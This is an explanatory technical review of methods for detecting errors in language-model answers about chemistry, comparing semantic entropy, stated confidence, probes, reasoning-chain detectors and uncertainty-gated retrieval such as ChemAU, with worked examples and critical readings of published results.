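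Semantic entropy works best for short answers. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) found that longer answers tend to produce more clusters, and that newer models write longer answers. If almost every sample forms its own cluster, the entropy is near its maximum for every question and no longer helps separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Stated confidence and internal states

A user can also ask the model to state its confidence from 0% to 100%. A related method, P(True), shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and takes the probability of the token for "true" as the confidence.

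A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal states. To train one, researchers collect answers, label them right or wrong, and record the model's state as it finishes each answer. The probe learns which patterns tend to accompany errors. Ruscio and Thompson used similar decoders to look for unselected answers, but those decoders searched for a particular token instead of a general sign of error.

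The table compares the measures on the prussiate example. The values for stated confidence and P(True) are also invented.

| Measure | Formula | Example | Access needed | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ | 0.40 | Token probabilities | 1 |
| Length-normalised score | (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n) | 0.86 | Token probabilities | 1 |
| Least likely token | max(−log p) | 0.51 | Token probabilities | 1 |
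| Agreement | Largest cluster ÷ all samples | 0.60 | Text only | Usually 5–10 |
| Semantic entropy | −Σ p log p | 0.67 | Text only, if p comes from counts | Usually 5–10 |
| Stated confidence | A number the model writes | 0.90 | Text only | 1 |
| P(True) | Probability of "true" | 0.70 | Token probabilities | 1, plus a short check |
| Probe | A trained classifier | – | Internal states and labelled answers | 1 |

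Higher values mean more uncertainty for two of the measures, the least likely token and semantic entropy. A probe can report either uncertainty or confidence, and for the remaining measures higher values mean more confidence. Another version of semantic entropy weights each sample by its probability instead of counting samples equally, so it also needs token probabilities.

### When are two chemical answers the same?

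Clustering can also fail by merging answers that differ. Liu and colleagues found that a widely used sentence-similarity model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, rated pairs of sentences with fundamentally different chemical content as almost identical. If such a model merged ferricyanide with ferrocyanide in the prussiate example, all ten samples would fall into one cluster. The entropy would drop from 0.67 to 0, and the language model would appear completely certain even though its answers were split between two compounds.

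Chemistry therefore needs its own tests of equivalence. For structures, a program can convert every SMILES string to canonical form and check for an exact match. A looser test compares molecular fingerprints, which are lists of the small substructures in each molecule. The Tanimoto similarity of two molecules is the number of substructures they share divided by the number that appear in either one. If two molecules have 20 different substructures between them and share 17, their similarity is 0.85.

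Li and colleagues used a similarity threshold of 0.85 to decide whether two generated molecules were equivalent. For retrosynthesis, they compared the sets of starting materials. The similarity threshold allows for near misses, but it can also count different compounds as the same. For example, a fingerprint that records only whether each substructure is present is usually identical for palmitic acid and stearic acid, because the two differ only in the length of a repetitive carbon chain.

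Comparing numerical answers across samples requires a tolerance. If a model gives a formation energy as −1.31, −1.33 and −1.30 electronvolts per atom in three samples, an exact comparison counts these as three different answers, although a chemist might accept any of them. The right tolerance depends on the property and on what the user needs the value for.

### Writing the same molecule another way

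Sampling can miss some inconsistencies because it repeats the same question. A model may give a stable answer for one SMILES string but a different answer for another string that represents the same molecule. Chen, Hong and Madireddy tested for this in their 2024 paper, *Quantifying Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, with a method they called question rephrasing. They used RDKit to generate alternative strings for each molecule, asked GPT-4 to rank the strings by how confidently it could interpret them, and then repeated the original task with the highest-ranked string.

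GPT-4 predicted the exact product for 25 of 100 reactions when given the original strings, but for only 7 when given the rewritten ones. GPT-3.5 fell from 19 to 4. Some of the drop may have come from the set-up. The worked examples in the prompt kept their original notation, so the rewritten molecule no longer matched their style. If the grading compared the strings exactly as written, it would also have rejected correct products written in an unusual way.

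Chen and colleagues also measured how well entropy separated right answers from wrong ones. They used the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For GPT-4's reaction predictions, the AUROC ranged from 0.86 to 0.99, depending on the number of samples and the notation. The highest values are imprecise because they came from the rewritten strings, where only about seven answers were correct.

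Entropy worked less well for yes-or-no questions about properties such as toxicity, with AUROCs from 0.55 to 0.77. A model that is guessing at a product will often give several different wrong ones, but a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, which the model can easily repeat in all five samples. Rewriting the molecules exposed some hidden instability, raising GPT-4's average entropy on all five sets of property questions, for example from 0.06 to 0.29 for activity against HIV.

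These models are old, and stronger ones read SMILES much better. The method is still useful because it can reveal errors that repeated sampling misses. It is also easy to apply in chemistry because software can guarantee that two strings describe the same molecule, whereas paraphrasing an ordinary question may change its meaning slightly.

### Two results that seem to conflict

Two studies from July 2026 appear to disagree about whether sampling can detect chemical errors. Li and colleagues found that semantic entropy didn't distinguish models that fabricated a lot from those that fabricated little. Polat and colleagues found that disagreement across samples caught 86% of wrong formulas for rare compounds.

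Li and colleagues took ten samples per prompt and averaged the entropy for each of five models. These were the four described earlier and a version of Chem-R that they had retrained to fabricate less. Average entropy ranged only from about 1.07 to 1.37, while the average fabrication score on the same tasks ranged from 2.4 for the retrained model to 26.4 for the worst one. If anything, models with higher entropy tended to hallucinate less, although five models are too few to establish a trend.

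Polat and colleagues looked at individual answers. They took eight samples per question and flagged an answer if the most common result appeared in no more than a quarter of the samples. They chose this threshold on a separate part of the data. They also tested semantic entropy on the same samples. The table shows the precision and recall of both methods. A detector that flagged answers at random would have a precision roughly equal to the share of wrong answers.

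| Claim | Wrong answers | Agreement: precision | Agreement: recall | Entropy: precision | Entropy: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular formula | 22% | 40% | 85% | 31% | 93% |
| Formation energy | 31% | 36% | 67% | 51% | 57% |
| Space group (a crystal's symmetry type) | 6% | 17% | 17% | 27% | 20% |

Both methods found most of the wrong formulas, but more than half of their flags were false alarms. For formation energies, agreement was barely more precise than random flagging. Semantic entropy did better because it grouped nearly equal values. The results for space groups are much less certain because the study recorded only 16 such errors.

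Checking agreement between samples can fail badly, as it did with Claude Sonnet 5. In a later part of the study, the method flagged 94% of the model's formation energies, including 94% of the correct ones. The method's precision was 28%, about the same as the share of all the model's values that were wrong, so the flags gave no information about which values were wrong. The values varied from sample to sample whether or not the model's main answer was right, whereas a model that knows a molecular formula tends to write the same formula every time.

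The two studies are compatible because they test different things. Li and colleagues compared averages for whole models, which can't show whether a given model's less certain answers contain more errors. For example, one model might vary its wording and structures more than another on every prompt and still vary most on the prompts it gets wrong.

The two studies also looked for different kinds of error. Polat and colleagues measured disagreement about a formula and checked whether that formula was right. Li and colleagues mostly measured disagreement about the final answer but counted false claims in the reasoning before it. Those claims often have little effect on the answer. In a separate test, replacing the functional groups named in the reasoning with wrong ones changed the entropy of the answers by only 0.03–0.04 in three of the models, while substituting reasoning about a different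 molecule raised it by 0.05–0.32. A detector that compares only the answers will therefore miss many fabricated claims. A detector that compared the claims themselves, for example by checking whether every sampled chain of reasoning mentions the same amine, might do better.

The 86% figure also depends on wrong answers varying from sample to sample. If a model hasn't learned a rare drug's formula, its eight guesses may all be different. The prussiate question has two obvious candidate answers, so the most common one will usually appear in at least half of the samples. In the invented example, agreement is 60%, far above the 25% threshold, so the detector would not flag the wrong answer. A higher threshold would catch it but also flag more correct answers.

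### Errors that the model repeats

Comparing samples cannot catch an error that appears in all of them. If the model gave the wrong answer "potassium ferricyanide" ten times out of ten, agreement would be 100% and semantic entropy would be 0, the same scores as for a consistently correct answer.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) use the term "self-consistent errors" for wrong answers that a model repeats across samples. They took each model's most probable answer to a question and, if it was wrong, drew 15 more samples. They counted the error as self-consistent only if every sample had the same meaning. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made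 up a larger share of the total.

The table shows AUROC ranges for four of the methods, across four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and both sets of questions.

| Method | Errors that vary | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised score | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe trained on the same kind of question | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

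Semantic entropy was among the best methods for detecting errors that varied, but the worst for repeated ones. On repeated errors, it often scored below 0.5, so it tended to rate them as more certain than correct answers. This follows from its definition, because a repeated error has almost no entropy, while a correct answer may vary a little.

The probes did best, so the models' internal states contain some information about errors that doesn't appear in their answers. But a probe needs labelled examples and may not work as well on a new subject. When Tan and colleagues trained a probe on trivia and tested it on science, or the reverse, its AUROC for repeated errors was 0.69–0.79. They didn't test chemical structures or formulas, where the patterns that signal an error might differ.

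A second model can help because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B repeatedly made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a repeated error. Tan and colleagues passed each answer through a second model, trained a probe on that model's internal states and combined it with the first model's probe. This raised the AUROC for detecting repeated errors to 0.81–0.93. The second model only has to read the answer once, so this takes much less compute than sampling from both models.

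Tan and colleagues plot how often errors are repeated but do not give percentages, though other studies allow rough estimates. In the trivia test by Kalai and colleagues, about a third of GPT-5's errors got past the two-attempt safeguard because the second attempt gave the same wrong answer. The share was also about a third for Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, and about two-thirds for Claude Opus 4.5, which had already left many questions unanswered when it was uncertain. More attempts would reduce these shares, because an error would have to appear in every attempt to get past the safeguard.

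In Polat and colleagues' chemistry results, the agreement detector missed 15% of wrong formulas and 33% of wrong formation energies. It can't catch an error that all eight samples repeat, so at most these shares of the errors were repeated in all eight. The researchers had expected models to confidently repeat the same wrong formulas for rare compounds, but the models' answers usually varied between samples.

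The type of question matters at least as much as the model. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) varied the format of multiple-choice questions, such as the order of the options or worked examples. Most errors stayed the same on TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, but many more answers changed with the format on Med-HALT, a medical test. Llama 2 13B Chat scored about 35% on Med-HALT in every format, but the format changed its answer to 60% of the questions.

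A model that lacks a fact, as it may with a rare drug's formula, is likely to guess inconsistently. But a model that has learned a common mistake, perhaps from many websites that link a trade name to the wrong compound, will probably repeat it, so sampling several answers would offer little protection.

Ganesh and colleagues conclude that detectors find inconsistent answers rather than incorrect ones. They tested four detectors on three benchmarks, averaging the scores for each of 16 models. The scores differed significantly between stable and unstable answers in 11 of the 12 combinations, and between right and wrong answers in six. None of those six involved TruthfulQA, where errors were mostly stable. The conclusion is a little too strong, since the detectors separated right from wrong answers in half the combinations. But it explains why a detector can do well on one test and fail on another.

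### Does stated confidence help?

Early chat models were badly overconfident when asked to state their confidence as a number. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) found that most of the confidences they gave were multiples of five between 80% and 100%, possibly because they imitated the way people talk about confidence. If a model gives 90% for almost every answer, the number is little help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

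Newer models still vary widely in calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) tested 15 leading models using the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. At 90% confidence, a wrong answer adds 0.81 and a right one adds 0.01. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and several models scored worse than a baseline of calibrated random guessing. The benchmark wasn't specific to chemistry.

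Polat and colleagues cite ChemBench, a 2025 comparison of language models with human chemists, as earlier evidence of overconfidence in chemistry. They also measured it themselves by asking four current models how likely their answers were to be correct. Average confidence was 87% and accuracy was 83%. This small gap could hide larger ones, because overconfidence on some answers can cancel underconfidence on others.

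Calibration error avoids this problem because it compares confidence with accuracy at each level of confidence. The four models had a calibration error of 0.139, or about 14 percentage points. Asking for the confidence together with the answer, instead of afterwards, raised average confidence to 91%. Calibration error in that test was 0.108, but the test covered a different set of answers, and the researchers don't regard the lower figure as an improvement. A score based on database checks was better calibrated than the models' own confidence on the same answers.

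An average overconfidence of four points is much less than the older models showed. But a chemist deciding whether to look up a particular formula needs wrong answers to have noticeably lower confidence than right ones, and calibration error doesn't measure that.

### Detectors for long reasoning chains

Most of these methods use only the answer, although the first mistake may come much earlier. Several newer detectors also use the reasoning. Published tests of the three described below cover general questions, mathematics and causal reasoning, but not chemistry.

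Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*, presented a method called RACE at the AAAI conference. It is based on a formula for the combined uncertainty of the reasoning R and the answer A to a question Q:

H(R, A | Q) = H(R | Q) + H(A | Q) − I(R, A | Q).

The first two terms are the uncertainty in the reasoning and in the answer. The last is the information they share, which is high when the reasoning strongly supports the answer. RACE takes one main response and five samples, and a small language model shortens each chain to its essential steps. The method then adds up four scores:

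- **Reasoning consistency:** how far the sampled chains contradict the steps of the main chain, with more weight on the steps that matter most to the answer
- **Answer uncertainty:** a version of semantic entropy that also considers how similar the answers within each cluster are
- **Alignment:** how hard it is to predict the sampled answers from the main chain
- **Coherence:** the share of names and other entities in the full reasoning that don't appear in the shortened version, as a sign of speculation

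In one example, a model was asked for the city where a company founded by Robert Smith has its headquarters. Three of its four responses gave New York, but their reasoning referred to different companies. A detector that compares only the answers would treat these three as consistent, whereas RACE can detect the conflicting reasoning.

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require linking several facts, RACE reached AUROCs of 0.77–0.81 for seven reasoning models. Ordinary semantic entropy reached 0.52–0.56 for the six models it could be run on. But RACE's improved answer measure reached 0.74–0.78 by itself, so adding the reasoning contributed only 0.01–0.04. With the samples generated in parallel, RACE took about 49% longer than generating a single response.

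RACE would need changes to work well in chemistry. Its answer score uses all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the same similarity model that Liu and colleagues found unable to distinguish chemically different sentences. It would also miss the prussiate error if every reasoning chain contained the same wrong identification followed by the same correct arithmetic.

*ChainUQ* (2026) combines the consistency of the reasoning with the model's internal states. One component estimates confidence in the conclusion from those states, and another adjusts the estimate using evidence from the reasoning chain. Like an ordinary probe, it requires full access to the model.

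Mao and Venkat (2026), in *Recurrent Confidence Chain*, use a single response and address the problem that confidence tends to rise in later steps. For each step i, their method averages the probabilities of the tokens most closely related to the previous step, which gives a local confidence qᵢ. It then combines this with the confidence carried over from earlier steps:

pᵢ = δqᵢ + (1 − δ)pᵢ₋₁.

The constant δ sets the weight of the current step. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reused the method with δ = 0.4. The prussiate answer shows the effect if we use the reported probabilities of "potassium ferricyanide" as the local confidence of each step.

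| Step | Local confidence | Carried-over confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.4 × 0.81 + 0.6 × 0.72 ≈ 0.76 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.4 × 1.00 + 0.6 × 0.756 ≈ 0.85 |

The final confidence is 0.85 instead of 1.00, because the method retains some of the doubt from step 1.

Mao and Venkat tested two models on Chinese college-entrance mathematics and a set of causal reasoning problems. For Qwen3-8B on the mathematics questions, the method's calibration error was 3.6%, compared with 14.0% for average token probability. It had the lowest calibration error in three of the four combinations of model and test. But good calibration doesn't guarantee good detection, because right and wrong answers can still have the same score.

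The uncertainty carried over from early steps also counts for less as a chain gets longer. With δ at 0.4, the first step has a weight of 36% in a three-step chain but only about 1% in a ten-step chain. If a model was uncertain about a compound's name in step 1 and then wrote nine confident steps of calculation, the final score would barely reflect that uncertainty. A detector that checked each step as the model wrote it could respond to the uncertainty before later steps reduced its weight.

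## Does calling in outside knowledge at uncertain steps work?

A gate compares a step's uncertainty score with a threshold. If the score crosses the threshold, the system consults an outside source, such as a document search, a database or another model. Otherwise it accepts the step. When the gate misses a wrong step, the error may reach the final answer. When it flags a correct step, the lookup wastes time, and a poor source may lead the model to replace a true statement with a false one.

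### When is a lookup worth its cost?

Suppose a step has a probability p of being wrong, and a wrong step costs E. A lookup costs c, repairs a share r of wrong steps and spoils a share h of correct ones. It is worthwhile if the errors it removes outweigh the errors it adds plus its own cost:

p × r × E > (1 − p) × h × E + c.

Solving for p gives the threshold above which the system should look the step up:

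p* = (h + c/E) / (r + h).

The table works this out for three invented cases.

| Source | r | h | c/E | Look up if the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable and cheap | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 8% |
| Reliable but expensive | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 41% |
| Cheap but unreliable | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 44% |

If a source is reliable and takes few resources to query, the system should check the name "yellow prussiate of potash" when the model has more than an 8% chance of being wrong. With an unreliable source, that threshold is over five times as high for the same model.

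A developer needs calibrated probabilities to use the formula directly. Without them, the developer can choose a threshold by trying several on questions with known answers, a method for which only the order of the scores matters.

A gate is useful only if some steps fall above the threshold and others below it. If a model is wrong about most of the recent drugs, looking up every one is simpler and probably better. The formula also treats r and h as fixed, but a real source covers some topics better than others. A step that is very likely wrong is still not worth flagging if the source has nothing on it. For this reason, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that a system should estimate not just how likely the chain is to fail but also whether stepping in now would change the outcome, which they call the intervention advantage.

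### How ChemAU gates a chain

ChemAU, the system that Liu and colleagues illustrate with the prussiate question, works as follows:

1. A general model writes a complete chain of reasoning. The prompt tells it to put a single piece of knowledge or inference in each step.
2. ChemAU scores the steps in order and accepts them until one crosses the threshold.
3. It sets the later steps aside and splits the flagged step into separate chemical claims.
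4. A small chemistry model judges each claim and supplies a correction where it finds a mistake. This model is a version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, which the researchers fine-tuned on chemical facts.
5. The general model receives the question, the accepted steps and the corrections, and writes a new continuation. ChemAU then scores the new steps in the same way.

The score for step i in a chain of L steps is

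Uᵢ = max(−log p) + α(L − i).

The first term is the least likely token's score. The second is meant to make the gate stricter for early steps, because later steps depend on them and wrong names tend to become more probable. ChemAU flags a step if Uᵢ exceeds a threshold θ. Because the formula includes the total length, the general model must finish the chain before ChemAU can score even the first step.

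The values Liu and colleagues report, θ = −1.5 and α = −0.08, don't fit the printed formula. Because max(−log p) is never negative, every step in a chain of up to 19 steps would score above −1.5, and ChemAU would consult the chemistry model every time. A negative α would also make the gate more lenient on early steps, which is the opposite of the stated purpose. The values make sense if the score uses log p instead of −log p and flags steps that fall below the threshold. The researchers probably did this, because they report that the position term made a difference, and under the printed formula it would make none in ordinary chains. They have posted only one version of the paper, dated 1 June 2025, so no revision settles the point.

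With the signs corrected, the gate works like this on a three-step chain.

| Step | Position term | Flagged if any token's probability is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.16 | e^(−1.34) ≈ 0.26 |
| 2 | −0.08 | e^(−1.42) ≈ 0.24 |
| 3 | 0 | e^(−1.50) ≈ 0.22 |

In step 1 of the prussiate answer, "potassium ferricyanide" has a probability of 0.72, which is far above 0.26 and would not trigger the gate by itself. The paper's illustration still shows ChemAU flagging that step, so either some other token must have been much less likely, or 0.72 is an average that includes an unlikely piece of the name.

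The position term hardly matters in a chain this short, since it changes the decision only when the least likely token has a probability between 0.22 and 0.26. Its effect is much larger in long chains. In a ten-step chain, ChemAU flags the first step if any token has a probability below 0.46, and in a 20-step chain, it flags the first step even if every token has a probability of 1. In long chains, the gate therefore comes close to always checking the opening steps, regardless of the token probabilities.

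### How good is the evidence for ChemAU?

Liu and colleagues took the chemistry questions from three multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows how often each model was right without ChemAU.

| Model | GPQA | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 20.4% | 27.4% | 15.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.4% | 36.9% | 13.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 22.6% | 49.6% | 16.3% |
| The chemistry model alone | 6.5% | 11.3% | 9.9% |

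The best published result is for LLaMA-3-8B on MMLU-Pro, where ChemAU raised accuracy from 27.44% to 53.56%, higher than the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored by itself. Liu and colleagues also tested ChemAU with parts removed. When they removed the chemistry model and only prompted the general model to retry steps flagged as doubtful, accuracy fell by up to 16.39 points according to the paper's text, or 14.87 according to a figure caption. Treating the whole reasoning chain as one unit, instead of scoring each step, lowered accuracy by an average of 10.20 points.

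The 26-point gain is too large to attribute to chance, but not all of it came from outside knowledge. If removing the chemistry model never lowered a score by more than 16.39 points, LLaMA-3-8B must still have scored at least 37.17% on MMLU-Pro without it. Almost 10 of the 26 points, or more, therefore came from flagging steps and trying again.

The GPQA results are much weaker evidence. The questions have four options, so guessing would score 25% on average, and all three general models did worse than that. Their percentages match 19, 18 and 21 correct answers out of 93 questions, and on such a small set, scores slightly below 25% could be bad luck. The scores still suggest that the models had little usable ability on these questions. This may be partly because the general models were limited to 1,024 tokens, and reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 often write more than that before they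 answer.

Liu and colleagues also compared their score with the plain measure, max(−log p), inside the same system. Their score did better in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, by at most 9.68 points, or nine questions out of 93. These consistent gains suggest that the position term helps somewhat, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

The chemistry model's own scores are low. On GPQA it got six of the 93 questions right, far fewer than guessing would, so it probably often failed to pick an option. A model with low exam scores can still give the correct formula for yellow prussiate of potash, K₄[Fe(CN)₆]. But the value of a lookup depends on r and h, the shares of steps it repairs and spoils, and Liu and colleagues measured neither. They also don't report checking whether the facts they used to train the chemistry model overlap with the test questions.

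The ChemAU paper's comparison with retrieval is inconsistent. According to the paper, adding retrieved passages to the prompt made the models less accurate than they were alone. But it also describes ChemAU's 53.56% accuracy as 22.60 points better than retrieval. That puts retrieval at 30.96%, above the 27.44% that LLaMA-3-8B scored alone, so retrieval helped in at least that case.

The whole-chain variant may have done worse because the chemistry model could not read or correct a complete chain, rather than because the uncertainty score was less precise. The chemistry model could handle only 100 tokens at a time, which is enough for a single claim but may be too few for a chain.

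Most importantly, none of these tests shows that the gate picks the right steps. Liu and colleagues don't report its recall or precision. They also don't compare it with a gate that flags the same number of steps at random, or with consulting the chemistry model at every step. If a random gate did as well, the benefit would come from the chemistry model and the extra attempts, not from the uncertainty score.

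### Gates that search for documents

ChemAU belongs to a family of methods that began with document retrieval, in which a program finds passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt. FLARE (2023) has a model draft its answer, and when a token's probability falls below a threshold, it retrieves passages and has the model rewrite that part. DRAGIN (2024) also monitors token probabilities but ignores common function words. To write a better search query, it uses the model's attention, which is how much weight the model gives each earlier token.

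*Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) compared 35 such methods using Llama 3.1 8B and six sets of 500 questions. Its table includes the two comparisons missing from ChemAU's, never retrieving and always retrieving. The figures below are accuracies, with the average number of searches per question in parentheses. The last column shows the best of 27 simple uncertainty measures, chosen separately for each set after the results were known, which slightly inflates its accuracies.

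| Questions | Never | Always (1) | FLARE | DRAGIN | Best simple measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.6% | 61.0% | 64.8% (1.4) | 66.6% (2.1) | 66.2% (0.3) |
| Natural Questions | 44.6% | 49.6% | 45.0% (2.1) | 48.0% (2.2) | 51.2% (0.8) |
| HotpotQA | 28.6% | 41.0% | 37.2% (4.1) | 43.0% (2.6) | 41.4% (1.0) |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 31.8% | 37.4% | 42.4% (2.9) | 45.6% (2.9) | 38.4% (1.0) |

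TriviaQA is the only set here on which gating clearly worked. The model could already answer many of the questions, retrieval often made its answers worse, and a simple gate beat both fixed rules while searching on fewer than a third of the questions. On the last two sets, which require linking several facts, the simple gates searched on almost every question.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested the score DRAGIN uses to decide when to search, and found that it was close to random at separating questions the model could answer from those it couldn't. DRAGIN's advantage on multi-step questions therefore more likely comes from searching two or three times with better queries than from searching at the right moments.

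Training can make a model's stated confidence a better guide to when it should retrieve outside information. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that models trained to state their confidence matched the reference answer exactly 41.6% of the time, averaged over five question sets, while retrieving for 48.1% of questions. They did better than always retrieving, and better than FLARE and DRAGIN, which searched far more often. Asking an untrained model for its confidence worked poorly.

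Some of the more striking claims for gating are inconsistent with the reported numbers. *Retrieval as a Decision* (Wang, Wei and Ling, 2025) presents TARG, a gate that uses the first 20 tokens of a draft answer to determine whether to retrieve. On TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B scored 80.8% without retrieval, 67.6% with it and 83.8% with TARG, which retrieved for about 0.1% of the questions. Retrieving that rarely can change at most about 0.1% of the answers, so something else about the gated runs must have produced the three-point gain over no retrieval.

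The same study's breakdown of individual questions is more informative. On 2.6% of all TriviaQA questions, Llama was uncertain and retrieval corrected its answer. On 15.2%, it was uncertain and retrieval turned a right answer into a wrong one. These figures are hard to reconcile with a retrieval rate of 0.1%. Llama's accuracy fell as its uncertainty rose, so the uncertainty score predicted wrong answers reasonably well, but it was a poor guide to which of them retrieval could fix.

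### Do gates beat a coin toss?

*Know Before You Fetch* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) gives the clearest account of when a gate can help. It compares each gate with the best simple rule that retrieves no more passages on average than the gate does. A simple rule either retrieves the same number of passages for every question or decides at random.

An invented example shows how the comparison works. Suppose retrieval would turn 20 of 100 wrong or right answers from wrong to right, turn another 10 from right to wrong and leave 70 unchanged. Retrieving for a random half of the questions gains 10 answers and loses 5 on average, a net gain of 5. A gate that also retrieves for half, but picks 15 of the fixable questions and only 4 of the fragile ones, has a net gain of 11. It beats the coin toss by 6 points. In general,

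accuracy of gate − accuracy of random choice = Cov(S, D),

where S is 1 if the gate retrieves and 0 if it doesn't, and D is +1 for an answer that retrieval fixes, −1 for one it spoils and 0 otherwise. The covariance in the example is 0.11 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.06.

A perfect gate would retrieve for the 20 fixable questions and none of the fragile ones, for a net gain of 20. Always retrieving gains 10 and never retrieving gains 0, so the perfect gate beats the better of these rules by 10 points. Dong and colleagues prove that this margin always equals the share of answers that retrieval fixes or the share that it spoils, whichever is smaller. If retrieval almost never spoils an answer, even a perfect gate can't improve much on always retrieving, unless the number of lookups is limited.

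The test used two Qwen3 models and about 2,000 questions per setting. In some settings the search covered a small pool of passages that usually contained the answer, and in others it covered 3.5 million Wikipedia passages. The table shows gains in percentage points over the best simple rule. The gains in the last column also account for the time the gate takes.

| Questions, model and source | Fixed | Spoiled | Gain, at most ½ passage | Gain, at most 2 passages | Gain at equal time, at most 2 passages |
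|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 8B, pool | 33.7% | 3.7% | +7.5 | +1.1 | −3.0 |
| Natural Questions, 8B, pool | 44.3% | 2.1% | +5.4 | +0.2 | −3.3 |
| TriviaQA, 8B, Wikipedia | 14.7% | 13.2% | +3.7 | +5.1 | +4.4 |
| Natural Questions, 8B, Wikipedia | 16.9% | 8.4% | +2.9 | +0.6 | −2.7 |
| TriviaQA, 32B, Wikipedia | 9.2% | 15.8% | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

The gate always helped when the budget allowed fewer passages than questions. With a larger budget, it helped substantially only in some of the settings that used Wikipedia, where the passages often led the model to replace correct answers with wrong ones. The model's confidence was a fair guide to whether a first passage would help (AUROC 0.63–0.74), but it was little better than chance at predicting whether the model needed five passages instead of one.

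The gate adds time because the model must first answer each question without passages to measure its confidence. For the 8B model on TriviaQA, this took 107 milliseconds, while retrieving and reading one passage from the pool took 146. If the gate skips a share s of the lookups, its average time is 107 + (1 − s) × 146 milliseconds, which is less than 146 only if s exceeds 107/146, or 73%. Across the seven settings, the gate had to skip between 73% and 96% of the lookups before it saved time over reading one passage for every question.

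ChemAU has a similar overhead, because it writes a full reasoning chain and then discards everything after the first flagged step. In chemistry, though, saving a fraction of a second may matter much less than avoiding a wrong formula. If a lookup adds little overhead, the choice between checking only uncertain steps and checking every step depends mainly on how often the source introduces an error into a correct step. A database that returns the exact record for a compound should rarely do this, but a small chemistry model might do it often.

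### What happens in specialised fields?

Most of these tests used general trivia. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) ran the comparison in medicine, using Qwen2.5-32B and 500 questions from each of three exams. The AUROC is for the model's confidence in its answers without retrieval. The last column applies Dong and colleagues' result to the published counts.

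| Exam | Never retrieve | Always retrieve | AUROC | Answers fixed / spoiled | Most a perfect gate could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 72.2% | 74.6% | 0.78 | 23 / 17 | 3.4 points |
| MMLU-Pro Medical | 80.8% | 79.4% | 0.89 | 11 / 13 | 2.2 points |
| MedXpertQA (specialist) | 14.8% | 26.0% | 0.51 | 66 / 13 | 2.6 points |

Confidence was a good guide on the two easier exams, where retrieval made little difference. On the specialist exam, where retrieval helped most, confidence was no better than chance. She and colleagues tried five ways of recalibrating it, and the best raised the AUROC from 0.506 to 0.507. They conclude that a medical system should always retrieve unless its developers have checked its confidence on the kind of question it will face.

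The conclusion is sensible, but the last column suggests a simpler reason for it. Retrieval spoiled few answers on the specialist exam, so even a perfect gate could have added only 2.6 points to always retrieving. The cost rule also supports always retrieving. Retrieval fixed 66 of the model's 426 wrong answers, so r is about 0.15, and it spoiled 13 of the 74 right ones, so h is about 0.18. If the lookup itself is free, the threshold is 0.18/(0.15 + 0.18), or roughly 53%. The model was wrong 85% of the time, well above that, so a developer could decide to retrieve for every question without measuring the model's confidence.

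In a smaller test on 200 of the specialist questions, retrieving at random scored 19.4%, while gates based on five different signals scored 17.5–19.0%. The worst gates trailed random retrieval by only about four questions. Always retrieving scored much higher, at 27.0%. The model also tended to repeat the same wrong answer across five samples, so agreement between samples was barely better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.52).

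She and her colleagues also asked five larger and newer models to state their confidence. These results are stronger evidence against gating, because the models answered 31–58% of the specialist questions correctly, which gave a good gate more room to help. The AUROC on that exam ranged from 0.41 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 0.61 for Qwen3.7-Plus. On MedQA, three of the models had AUROCs of 0.82–0.87. The other two were close to chance, but they made so few mistakes on MedQA that their estimates are imprecise.

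Technical vocabulary can also trigger retrieval when nothing is wrong. In *QuCo-RAG*, Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested several triggers on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, using a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Trigger | Accuracy | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 55.2% | 0 |
| After every sentence | 61.1% | 5.74 |
| FLARE | 63.4% | 2.79 |
| DRAGIN | 55.2% | 1.69 |
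| QuCo-RAG | 66.4% | 0.93 |

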